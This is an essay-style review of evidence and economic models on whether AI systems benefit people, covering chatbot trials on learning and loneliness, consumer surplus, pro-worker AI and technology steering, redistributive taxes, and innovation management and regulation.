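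During practice, students' marks were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than with books alone, and 127% higher with the tutoring version. In an exam taken afterwards without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the book group. Judged by practice marks alone, both chatbots would have seemed excellent for learning. The exams came right after the practice, so the experiment can't show either chatbot's effect over a school year, but it does suggest that ImpactBench's poor scores for learning are worth worrying about.

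Several trials have tested whether chatbots help with loneliness. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activations, the researchers could make it anything from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, simulated emotion and personal stories.

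Warmth made no detectable difference to health. People who talked to the warmer versions scored the same on emotional health as those who talked to the colder ones (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and almost the same on social health (0.04). These intervals are narrow enough that the trial would probably have detected any effect large enough to matter. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more, as people assigned to discuss their emotions and personal lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people assigned to discuss British politics.

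But everyone in these groups talked to an AI, so the result shows that a warm chatbot is no better for people than a cold one, but not whether either is better than no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues had another 1,506 people talk to the model only once, but they did not randomly assign people between that group and the month-long one.

A smaller, 21-day trial used a different baseline. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 participants either chatted every day with Replika, a companion app, or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. This is weaker evidence of no effect because the trial was small. In a simple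 comparison of two groups of about 90 people, researchers would miss a real effect of a third of a standard deviation roughly four times in ten.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of about that size from a trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. Its chatbot checks on the user's mood and suggests activities such as complimenting someone. The researchers randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to get access to the app or join a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations, so the average app user felt better than about 63% of the control group. Their loneliness also fell faster. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

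The control group was essential for measuring the app's effect. Loneliness fell in both groups, as one would expect while students settle in, so data from app users alone would have overstated the app's benefit. Flourishing scores hardly changed among app users over the term but slipped in the control group, so the same data would have understated the benefit for flourishing.

The statistics are a reason to be cautious about these results. Most of the tests of whether the groups diverged only just reached significance, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the eleven outcomes in the main results. The students on the waiting list also knew they were getting nothing. Cachia and colleagues accept that some of the gain may have come from feeling supported or from wanting to please the researchers, and word games might have helped as much. The researchers' financial ties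 to the app are a weaker reason for caution. Two of them work for the company that makes it and a third owns shares in it, but colleagues without such ties collected the data.

None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) follows Character.AI users for about a year and links sustained companionship with lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. It had no randomised control group, so people whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

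### What people would pay

Even a good trial may not predict what happens when a billion people use a system. Suppose an AI résumé writer doubles its users' chances of an interview in a trial. If employers hold the same number of interviews as before, those users have taken places from other applicants, and once everyone uses the résumé writer, nobody is better off.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the best-known economic measure for whole countries, is poorly suited to measuring the good AI does. GDP is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces. A free chatbot has no price, so it enters GDP only indirectly, such as through the advertising or subscriptions that pay for it. If someone used to pay $30 to have a letter translated and now gets an equally good translation for free, GDP falls by $30 even though she has $30 more to spend.

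Consumer surplus is a better measure of what users gain. It is the most each user would pay for a product minus what they actually pay, added up over all users. Suppose three people value a chatbot at $50, $25 and $5 a month. The company first charges $20 a month and then makes it free. For simplicity, assume the chatbot costs nothing to run and shows no advertisements.

| | At $20 a month | Free |
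|---|---|---|
| People who use it | 2 | 3 |
| Spending counted in GDP | $40 | $0 |
| Consumer surplus | $30 + $5 = $35 | $50 + $25 + $5 = $80 |

When the price drops to zero, users gain $45 and the company loses $40. The overall gain of $5 is what the chatbot is worth to the third person, who didn't find it worth paying for before. But GDP falls by $40.

For products with a price, economists can estimate consumer surplus from how many people stop buying as the price rises. For free services, including free chatbots, they have to create a price, which they can do by offering people money to stop using the service. In 2016, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered Facebook users various sums to give it up for a month, and enforced some of the choices so that people had a reason to answer honestly. The share who accepted each offer traces out a demand curve, and the median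 user wanted about $48.

Dollar values have a well-known bias toward richer people, who can pay more. A lonely pensioner who would pay $5 for a chatbot may get more out of it than an executive who would pay $50. Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's dollars, but they have to choose the weights.

The problem is deeper if using the product is bad for the user. The students in Turkey might well have paid for the ordinary chatbot, which made practice much easier, and their payments would have counted as a benefit even though they learned less. Better information might help here, because a student who knew about the exam results could change her mind about paying.

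Information may not be enough if the product changes what people want. Kirk and colleagues tracked how much people liked their chatbot and how much they wanted to keep it. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, the warm versions left people about 6 points more eager for future AI companionship. Over the four weeks, people also became sadder about the conversations ending, and about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The study did not ask what people would pay to keep their chatbot, but a company that asked them might have found a growing consumer surplus without a matching improvement in their health.

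In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. The median user had asked for about $100 to do so, which implies a very large surplus across all users. But those who left became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations. The $100 may still have been reasonable, because those who left also knew less about the news, and someone who values understanding for its own sake could reasonably accept a slightly lower mood in exchange. After the four weeks, though, they valued Facebook less than people who had stayed, so part of the original price seems to have come from habit.

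## What economists say markets will underproduce

Consumer surplus measures what people gain as users of a product. But most adults also work, and a product that benefits them as customers can lower their pay. A free translation app, for example, saves tourists money but takes business from translators. Economists have therefore asked which kinds of AI the market gives companies reason to build, and whether other kinds would leave more people better off.

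What markets underproduce depends on the direction of innovation as well as its speed. *Distorted Innovation* (2023) compares antibiotics with dietary supplements. Both came from new research, and billions of people have taken them, but most people would agree that antibiotics have done far more good. AI offers similar choices. Navigation software lets people who don't know a city work there as drivers, whereas self-driving cars could replace drivers.

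In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek worries that technology has been leaving workers behind for decades. Real American GDP per head has roughly doubled since 1980, while the median worker's real wage has grown by barely 10%. It is unclear from these figures how much of the gap comes from technology, since trade and weaker unions may also have held wages down.

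### Two technologies

Suppose an economy consists of a worker who earns 20 and an owner of capital who earns 80. Firms can adopt technology X or technology Y, but not both.

| | Worker | Owner | Total output | Gain in summed log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 | 80 | 100 | – |
| Technology X | 18 | 92 | 110 | 0.034 |
| Technology Y | 24 | 81 | 105 | 0.195 |

Under log utility, the same percentage rise in income adds the same amount to anyone's wellbeing, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much to the worker as to the owner. Y increases wellbeing by ln(24/20) + ln(81/80), or about 0.195. X yields more output, but Y adds nearly six times as much to wellbeing.

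Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, study when a society should prefer technologies like Y. Joseph Stiglitz is a Nobel laureate in economics. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) set out the mathematics in an earlier draft with the same title. They imagine a planner who wants to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility:

W = θ₁u₁(c₁) + θ₂u₂(c₂) + … + θₙuₙ(cₙ)

Here cᵢ is what person i consumes, and θᵢ is the weight the planner gives to that person. If the planner can move income between people at no cost, she should choose the technology that yields the most output and then share out the proceeds. In the example she would choose X, because she could then move 8 from the owner to the worker, leaving them with 26 and 84, and both would be better off than under Y.

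If she can't move income, people consume only what they earn from their labour and capital. She should then adjust the technology until

θ₁u₁′Δ₁ + θ₂u₂′Δ₂ + … + θₙuₙ′Δₙ = 0

where Δᵢ is the effect of a small further change on person i's earnings, and uᵢ′ is the value of an extra dollar to that person. With equal weights and only X and Y to choose from, she would pick Y.

Competitive firms choose the technology with the highest output, so they adopt X whether or not anyone redistributes the income. The market underproduces Y only by the standards of someone who cares about the worker's share and can't redistribute income afterwards. That person could change the firms' choice by taxing X or subsidising Y. Under the formula Korinek and Stiglitz derive, a technology receives a subsidy if it tends to raise the earnings of people who would benefit more than average from an extra dollar.

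Real governments can redistribute income, but taxes discourage some work and investment. Suppose that only part of each dollar taken from the owner reaches the worker, and that the planner always makes the best transfer she can. X is then better if more than about 55 cents of each dollar arrives, and Y is better otherwise. This fits Korinek and Stiglitz's conclusion that steering is worth more when social safety nets are less efficient.

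Safety researchers would have little reason to look for Y. They might notice that X cuts the worker's income by a tenth and count this as a harm from AI. But if firms adopted neither technology, nobody would be worse off than today, and the worker would still miss out on the extra 4 from Y.

### What makes a technology good for workers

Korinek and Stiglitz identify three properties that make an innovation desirable for workers: how well it complements labour, how poor the affected workers are relative to other people, and labour's share of the value of the goods involved. A tool that increased demand for home care would probably do well on all three, since carers earn little and care consists mostly of their time.

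It is hard to tell whether a technology complements labour, because making workers more productive doesn't always raise their pay. Suppose a ride-hailing app lets each driver make 15 trips a day instead of 10, but the fare has to fall from $10 to $6 before passengers want the extra trips. Each driver's daily takings fall from $100 to $90. Korinek and Stiglitz think something like this happened in ride-hailing.

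Their model even implies that workers may gain more from better machines than from tools that make them faster. In an economy with equal amounts of capital and labour, the ratio of wages to the return on capital is

wage ÷ return on capital = (a_L ÷ a_K)^ρ

where a_L and a_K are the productivity of labour and capital, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is −1, replacement is hard, and doubling the productivity of capital doubles the ratio in workers' favour. If ρ is 0.5, replacement is easy, and the same improvement cuts the ratio by 29%. Most economists who study capital and labour assume that ρ is negative. Capable AI could change that, and the advice to improve machines would then be bad advice for workers.

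Another part of the model suggests that some steering could be done with little loss of output. Suppose machines make up 60% of an economy's productive resources, and every task goes either to a machine or to a person. Output is highest when machines do 60% of the tasks, and their owners then receive 60% of the income. A planner who has log utility, weights workers and owners equally, and cannot redistribute income would automate only about 55% of tasks. Output would fall by 0.5%, and workers' income would rise by 12%. Output falls so little because, near the maximum, automating one more task adds almost nothing to it. Automating only 40% of tasks would reduce output by about 8%.

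Firms sometimes automate too much, even judged by output alone. Suppose a company's product earns 100, of which its skilled workers can demand 50 because nobody else knows how to make it. A machine that made these workers replaceable might reduce earnings to 90 and the workers' share to 30. The owners would install it, since their share would rise from 50 to 60. Korinek and Stiglitz find that firms pursue such innovations. They also find that firms give too little weight to the meaning, identity and companionship that people get from their jobs, because the market doesn't price these properly.

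### When steering loses its value

As technology devalues labour, the benefits of steering it first rise and then, past a critical threshold, fall. In an invented example with the same pattern, a worker receives a wage plus 5 in public support. Her wellbeing is −1,000 divided by her income, which gives even more weight to poverty than log utility does. The government can either steer technology to raise her wage by a fifth or increase her support by 1.

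| Wage | Gain from steering | Gain from extra support |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 23.8 |

As her wage falls from 20 to 5, steering becomes more valuable because she needs the money more. But a fifth of a very small wage is very little money, so at a wage of 1 the extra support helps her over four times as much as steering does. Whether steering's value rises at first depends on how much weight poverty gets, and with log utility it would have fallen from the start.

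Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that beyond the threshold, the best policy shifts towards redistribution, and steering focuses more on wellbeing than on making labour productive. Designers would then care more about whether a product improved people's lives than whether it raised wages, so they would need some account of what makes a life good. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* goes further and finds that a utilitarian planner would gradually phase out work as machines produced more and labour lost value. People who were unproductive and disliked their jobs would stop working first.

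Without redistribution, this would be a very unequal world. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that labour is spread fairly evenly, since nobody can accumulate extra brains, but a small group owns most capital and an even smaller one owns AI services. Korinek argues in his essay for INET that governments should steer technology now and prepare other sources of income for later. He suggests public stakes in AI companies or a "Seed Universal Income", which would grow automatically as the economy earned more from sources other than labour. Preparing early seems sensible, since nobody knows where the threshold is and a new income system would take years to build.

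### Pro-worker AI

Korinek and Stiglitz model the whole economy. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson instead try to identify which tools would help workers. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they distinguish five kinds of technological change.

| Kind of change | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
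|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electrician swaps a hand tool for an electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | The cable stripper gets lighter and faster | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A medical technician reads blood oxygen from a finger clip, without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
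| Creating new tasks | Fibre-optic networks need people who can plan and install them | Rises | Rises | Yes |

They illustrate the differences with aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. One imaginary tool watches through a camera on the mechanic's hard hat and gives such clear instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the job. Airlines would save money, but they would have no reason to keep paying for the mechanics' expertise.

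A different tool suggests tests, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. Mechanics who used it could take on harder repairs, but novices could also compete for work that only experienced mechanics used to do. The tool that Acemoglu and colleagues consider unequivocally pro-worker retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the mechanics who learn it don't displace other workers.

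They reason that expertise earns a good wage only if it is both needed and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost any adult could learn to be a crossing guard in a few days. Automation removes the need for expertise and levelling makes it less scarce, while a new task creates a need for expertise that few people have.

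History partly supports this argument. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, and labour's share of income rose for most of the twentieth century despite extensive automation. But the new jobs didn't always go to the people who had lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

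Acemoglu and colleagues think companies are neglecting pro-worker AI, though they admit that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely partly on anecdotes. They say such tools may be less profitable or may not work well enough, but doubt that this is the whole explanation. Managers may automate to weaken a union or to win back profits that skilled workers have been able to claim. Developers who have built a business on automation software have reason to keep selling it, and start-ups build what large companies want to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science that treats building machines that can exceed every human ability as the field's highest goal.

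The economists consider nine policies. The one that draws on the most money is using public spending on health care and education. Government insurance pays for 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spend on health, so officials could, for instance, reimburse care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. Government would need more AI expertise to do this, and building it is another of the nine policies. Research grants could support work on how people and AI collaborate, and prize competitions could reward the best tools. Tax reform would stop the tax code from favouring software over employees, and antitrust enforcement would make room for companies with other business models. Workers would get more say in how employers use AI, and the law would protect them from employers and developers who train AI on their expertise without paying. Looser licensing rules would let people with better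 tools do jobs now reserved for others.

Much of their case for collaboration depends on AI being unreliable. A tool has to be almost flawless to work alone, but a doctor can benefit from an imperfect aid, such as a stethoscope. They wrote in February 2026 that AI could not yet automate most expert work, and that machines better than people at everything were still far off. The argument gets weaker as AI completes more expert work alone. Microsoft's diagnostic system already does better on written cases than general physicians. If this spread to most occupations, the economy would move towards the point where redistribution does more good than steering.

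### Gans's objections

The economist Joshua Gans also prefers technologies that spread income more evenly, but he wrote in his newsletter that he was not sure anyone knew what pro-worker AI was. He sees a paradox in the definition, which requires a technology to expand workers' capabilities and make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because few people have it, so if a tool gives everyone the same ability, nobody can charge much for that ability.

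The two aims can conflict but don't have to, because the price of expertise also depends on demand. New kinds of work can raise demand for expertise faster than people acquire it. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. But the scarcity may not last. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that mechanics who retrain for spacecraft may one day resent a tool that trains newcomers even faster.

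Gans adds that education also levels expertise. Literate people did very well when few others could read, but they lost that advantage once schools taught everyone. Few people would call universal education bad for workers, so it seems odd to deny the pro-worker label to software that has the same effect.

Acemoglu and colleagues call levelling ambiguous, yet their licensing proposal would encourage it. Their programme for pro-worker AI would therefore promote some AI that fails its own test for being clearly pro-worker. Korinek and Stiglitz handle this better by weighing one worker's gain against another's loss. Suppose a diagnostic tool raises a nurse's pay from $50,000 to $60,000 and lowers a doctor's from $250,000 to $240,000. With log utility, the nurse's utility rises by 0.182 and the doctor's falls by 0.041. A planner who weighs both workers equally would welcome the tool, even though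 total pay stays the same and the doctor is worse off.

Gans also thinks a technology's effects are too hard to predict. One example in the paper is an AI aid that would suggest how a teacher could group pupils and what to teach each group. The aid might lead schools to hire more teachers, or it might let more people teach well and so lower what good teachers can earn.

Other examples in the paper have the same problem. A search tool for patent examiners is pro-worker if they use the time it saves to examine inventions more deeply, but may only save labour if they finish sooner instead. An assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks is probably similar technology to the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues say the two differ in intention. That makes it hard for a funder to pick the right invention in advance, though it could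 still pay for trials that track workers' wages and independence after an employer adopts a tool.

His most basic complaint is that they don't clearly identify what the market fails to price, the way it fails to price pollution from fossil fuels. Without that, he sees the nine policies as a "laundry list" of things they would like anyway. Korinek and Stiglitz's model partly supports him. In its simplest version, the market is efficient in the economist's sense, since switching from X to Y would make the owner worse off. The objection to X is about who gets the income. But a machine that reduces output just to weaken workers' bargaining position is wasteful even in the economist's sense, and so is a firm's neglect of what people value in their jobs. It is unclear how much of today's investment in AI has either fault.

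### How benchmarks influence what gets built

Besides responding to prices and taxes, AI researchers compete on benchmarks. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks push them towards building systems that replace people. Researchers usually consider a problem solved when an AI system working alone beats people working alone. A researcher who wants a high score therefore has little reason to build a system that asks good questions, admits uncertainty or helps its user learn.

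Suppose system P scores 92 alone and 93 with a skilled person, while system Q scores 85 alone and 97 with the same person. A standard leaderboard would rank P higher, but anyone planning to work with the system should choose Q. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study finding that raising an AI's accuracy can make a human–AI team perform worse, because people find its mistakes harder to anticipate.

One proposal is to evaluate AI in three tiers. Developers would keep the cheap tests in which an AI works alone, use simulated people to try out ways of collaborating, and test with real people before deployment. The last tier would measure the results people and AI achieved together, how smoothly they collaborated, and how the work affected the people, including how much they learned and whether they still felt in control. Some systems would also need to perform well alone. A self-driving car, for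 example, has to drive safely without help, but it also shares the road with human drivers.

An obvious objection is that recruiting people is far slower than running a program on a fixed set of questions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that outside firms could recruit participants quickly, as they already do for clinical trials, and that researchers could share platforms and keep the most expensive tests for systems close to release. They accept that simulated people may not tire, show the usual biases or vary as real people do. Another objection is that existing research on human–computer interaction already covers this. They answer that its surveys and trained observers can't keep up with leaderboards that receive hundreds of remote submissions.

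Their proposal would probably produce better collaborators, but that isn't enough to help workers. A system could raise a team's score by doing nearly all the work itself, so they also measure what happens to the people. Even a real improvement in teamwork could lower pay if customers didn't want much more of what the team produced, as in the ride-hailing example. They also don't show how much benchmarks affect the products companies sell, and a company that expects to save money by replacing staff would still want to do so after the leaderboards changed.

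### Taxes as an alternative

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, consider redistributing the gains from AI rather than changing the technology. In their model, AI is a product of labour. Some workers, such as routine coders, compete with AI. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, help build it and have skills that are useful elsewhere. Nurses, managers and others do neither. As AI becomes more productive, the coders' wages fall, the engineers' grow faster than GDP, and the nurses' grow in line with GDP. Total output rises, so a tax on the engineers could fund transfers that leave every group better off than before AI.

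The right level for the tax depends on its aim. The following figures are invented. They are based on equal numbers of coders and engineers and exclude the nurses.

| Stage | Coder's wage | Engineer's wage | Tax to keep the coder at 100 | Tax to give both the same income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Early | 80 | 140 | 14% | 21% |
| Middle | 60 | 250 | 16% | 38% |
| Late | 50 | 600 | 8% | 46% |

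Jackson and Kanik prove that, in their model, the tax rate needed just to protect the coder's old standard of living rises at first, then falls as the engineer's wage grows and a smaller fraction of it covers the coder's loss. They also prove that the rate has to keep rising if the government wants both groups to gain equally from AI.

They also consider an AI monopoly. A monopolist charges more, so firms adopt AI more slowly. Coders lose less and engineers gain less, but the total gain is also smaller. Early on, the monopolist's profits are too small to compensate the coders, so the government has to tax the engineers as well. Later, a tax on profits can fund all of the compensation.

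In this model, people work the same amount however much the government taxes their wages. Redistribution therefore wastes nothing, and the planner should choose X, as she would in the two-technology example. The results help work out who could compensate whom, but they can't show that taxes are better than steering, because the model leaves out the main reason to steer. Korinek and Stiglitz also doubt that a country could politically sustain the large transfers it would need if AI displaced much of its workforce. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that taxing the rich is not enough, because workers of all skill levels need a way to take part in growth.

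In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) model the American economy and its tax system. They find that a government should tax robots as long as today's routine workers, who are too far into their careers to switch occupation, are still working. Once those workers retire, the best tax on robots is zero, because younger people can choose their training with automation in mind. This result depends on there being other occupations to train for, which is much less certain with AI than it was with factory robots.

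### What has happened to jobs

According to Fortune, American companies laid off 1.2 million people in 2025, 58% more than the year before. More than 50,000 of these layoffs, about 4% of the total, were directly related to AI. Acemoglu takes the figures as a sign that AI-related job losses have already begun.

The layoff figures are weak evidence of whether AI caused the cuts. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or it might keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The figures also leave out people companies never hired because AI was doing the work, as well as the new jobs that Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street Institute told Fortune he expects technological progress to create.

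Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 52% of American workers were worried about how AI would affect their jobs. Among those who used AI at work, 42% expected it to reduce their future opportunities, compared with 30% of those who didn't. Users may know better what AI can do, but they may also just work in occupations more exposed to it.

Kulveit and colleagues report that Anthropic's automatic classification counted 52% of tasks as augmenting the user, up from 47% in 2025. This increase is somewhat hopeful, but the classification does not account for effects on other workers. A lawyer whose AI assistant helps her draft contracts twice as fast would count as augmented, even if her firm then hired one fewer junior lawyer.

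Studies of particular tools can show the effect on workers more directly. Food couriers in China have to phone customers to get into locked buildings, and couriers with hearing impairments used to complete fewer orders and receive more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024, one delivery platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and text to speech during these calls. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the gap in reviews closed, and the couriers with hearing impairments began to outperform the others, probably because they had spent more time on the job. The chatbot automated the phone calls, a small part of the job that had kept these couriers from making full use of their other skills.

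## How innovation management would choose and guide AI projects

Innovation management is the study of how organisations select new technologies, develop them and get people to use them. For example, a medical supplier with ten ideas and money for two has to choose which to fund, decide at each stage whether to carry on, and persuade hospitals to buy the result. Most work in the field is about doing this profitably. The innovation scholar Joe Tidd noted in 2021 that ISO 56002, the international standard on managing innovation, doesn't mention ethics. But a government or charity that wants AI that markets neglect faces the same tasks.

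### Oliveira's letter

Eugénio Oliveira, a computer scientist at the University of Porto, brought beneficial AI to this field in *Beneficial AI* (2017), a letter to the *Journal of Innovation Management*. He endorsed the first Asilomar principle and argued that people and machines should solve complex problems together and perhaps learn from each other. He did not want machines to replace people everywhere. He was enthusiastic about AI but thought others were overselling it and that the impact of superintelligent systems might be decades away.

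Oliveira proposed several remedies for AI's dangers, including data curators who would make sure that the records a system learns from are trustworthy. He pointed out that a system could learn from hundreds of thousands of cancer cases and still fail to recognize a rare type if the few relevant cases were missing.

He also wanted a human in the loop, meaning a person takes part in the system's decisions. He had built software this way for airline operations and for ships with critical damage, where the officers in charge remain responsible. Designers have to plan for this from the start, so he recommended specification methods from software engineering, which describe what each program should do before anyone writes it. He conceded that a human in the loop might not be enough, since a drone can do harm even while someone monitors it.

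Oliveira's most unusual remedy was to give machines states that resemble emotions. A variable representing fear, for example, could rise after bad experiences, change how the machine reasons, and then gradually fade. A delivery robot that had just bumped into someone would drive more cautiously for a while. Oliveira expected such states to make harmful decisions less likely, but he reported no experiment. Designers would also have to choose which experiences raise the variable. A robot whose fear rose only when it was damaged might still be careless with people.

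Finally, he called for accountability, responsibility and transparency. If a self-driving car injures someone, its hardware builders, programmers, licensing authorities and owner should all be accountable. Researchers should build systems that can justify their decisions logically, something he thought deep learning could not do. Outsiders should be able to see how a system reached a decision, because otherwise they can't contest it.

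Nearly all of these remedies are safeguards. A company could apply every one of them to a system that sells people things they don't need, and it would still do little good. Data curation is a partial exception, because adding the missing cancer cases would help patients. But Oliveira gave no method for finding the projects in which cooperation between people and machines would do the most good, which is surprising in a journal about innovation. He quoted Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker as saying that nobody had agreed on how to assess AI's effects on people, and this may be part of the reason, since it is hard to choose projects for their benefits without some way to measure them.

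### Getting developers to want it

A method for choosing projects helps only if developers follow it. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes two ways to influence them. Extrinsic measures constrain developers, for example by banning a design, or give them incentives, such as grants or taxes. Intrinsic measures make developers want to build beneficial AI. Baum thought that earlier research had concentrated on extrinsic measures, and that intrinsic ones mattered at least as much.

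One of his reasons is that people's attitudes can determine whether an extrinsic measure works. Laws requiring owners to clean up after their dogs work with hardly any enforcement, because most people agree with them. A ban on burning the American flag might lead to more burning, because it would turn the act into a protest. Engineers who saw the point of a safety test would probably look hard for problems, while engineers who resented it might do only the paperwork.

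Baum had little research on AI developers to draw on, so he used studies of other people. In one, published by the psychologist Edward Deci in 1971, students who had been paid to solve puzzles spent less of their free time on them once the payments stopped. If engineers respond the same way, a temporary bonus for finding safety flaws could leave them less interested in finding flaws than they were before.

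In another study he cites, Wesley Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more unless the message included a smiling face to show approval. Trying to shame the AI industry with statistics could backfire in the same way. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 90% of AI companies do no research on responsible AI. Publicising that figure might embarrass some of them, but the companies that do such research might conclude that they needn't bother.

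Baum suggested cultivating social norms among AI researchers, choosing messengers they respect, framing beneficial AI attractively and stigmatizing AI that isn't beneficial. Nobody seems to have tested whether these measures change what developers build. Baum also asked for more study of AI communities, and some now exists. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether public debate and companies' priorities reflect researchers' views (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

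Some developers have concerns of their own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Their intrinsic motives led them to ask for an extrinsic measure, perhaps because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. The statement is weak evidence of what they will build, since signing it is much easier than giving up a profitable product.

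### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation tries to build this kind of concern into the research process. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) describes four practices. Anticipation means thinking through what a technology might lead to, including unintended effects. Inclusion means listening to the public and others with a stake in the technology. Reflexivity means researchers and funders examine their own assumptions and motives. Responsiveness means they change course when they learn something that matters.

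They developed the framework partly through a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The researchers planned to pump water up a kilometre-long hose to a balloon, to test equipment that might one day spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. An independent panel asked for more work on the social questions before the test went ahead. In 2012 the project's leaders cancelled the test, partly because a patent application had created a conflict of interest. The four practices probably contributed to this decision, though campaigners had also opposed the test.

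Canceling a test is easier than withdrawing a technology that millions of people use. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma this creates. Early on, people can still control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are obvious, control is expensive and slow.

Collingridge also suggested that societies cope by keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose mistakes they can correct, and relying on many small units instead of a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think later writers have neglected these suggestions. For example, a hospital can drop a diagnostic system that turns out badly if it has kept its trained staff and can switch to a second system, but it will be stuck with the mistakes for much longer if it has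 dismissed the staff and signed a ten-year contract.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) propose an "adaptive sandbox", in which a company can use an uncertain technology up to a set limit without extra tax, and the regulator changes the limit as evidence arrives. A diagnostic system might start with 10,000 patients and move to 100,000 if they do well. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the regulator the best guaranteed result across the company's possible preferences and ways of learning about the technology. But a low limit will not reveal harms that appear only when almost everyone uses a product, as with an AI résumé writer that helps its first users at other applicants' expense.

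Genus and Stirling complain that responsible innovation often starts too late to affect the most important choice. Organisations pick a technology and then consult people about how to introduce it, when they could have started with a social problem and asked which technology would suit it best. Genus and Stirling also criticise European policy for counting all the jobs an innovation creates without comparing them with the jobs the same money could have created elsewhere.

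It is also unclear why a company would look for harms in its own product. Figueroa and colleagues recall that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, but never delivered it and later disbanded the team. They use a model to show how regulation can discourage companies from investigating harms. In a simplified version, a product earns 100 if it succeeds. A firm that spends a share p of its resources on investigating harms succeeds with probability 1 − p and learns the harm with probability p. The regulator does not investigate harms itself.

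If the regulator allows products whose harms are unknown, and fines firms only for known harms, the firm will spend nothing on investigation. Looking for harms would make success less likely and expose the firm to fines. But suppose the regulator bans any product whose harms are unknown, and fines the firm 40 once they are known. The firm then earns money only if it both succeeds and learns the harm:

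expected profit = (1 − p) × p × (100 − 40)

This is highest when p is one half, so the firm spends half its resources on investigation and expects to earn 15. If the fine were 100, the firm would have nothing to gain and would again spend nothing.

In the full model, a firm has no reason to investigate harm before a launch if the rules lead the regulator to make efficient decisions afterward. A government that wants firms to investigate therefore has to accept some inefficient decisions later, such as banning certain products without proof of harm. Competition makes each firm investigate less, but the chance that at least one of them learns the harm can still rise. For example, if a monopolist had a 30% chance of learning it and two competitors had a 20% chance each, the competitors' combined chance would be 36%.

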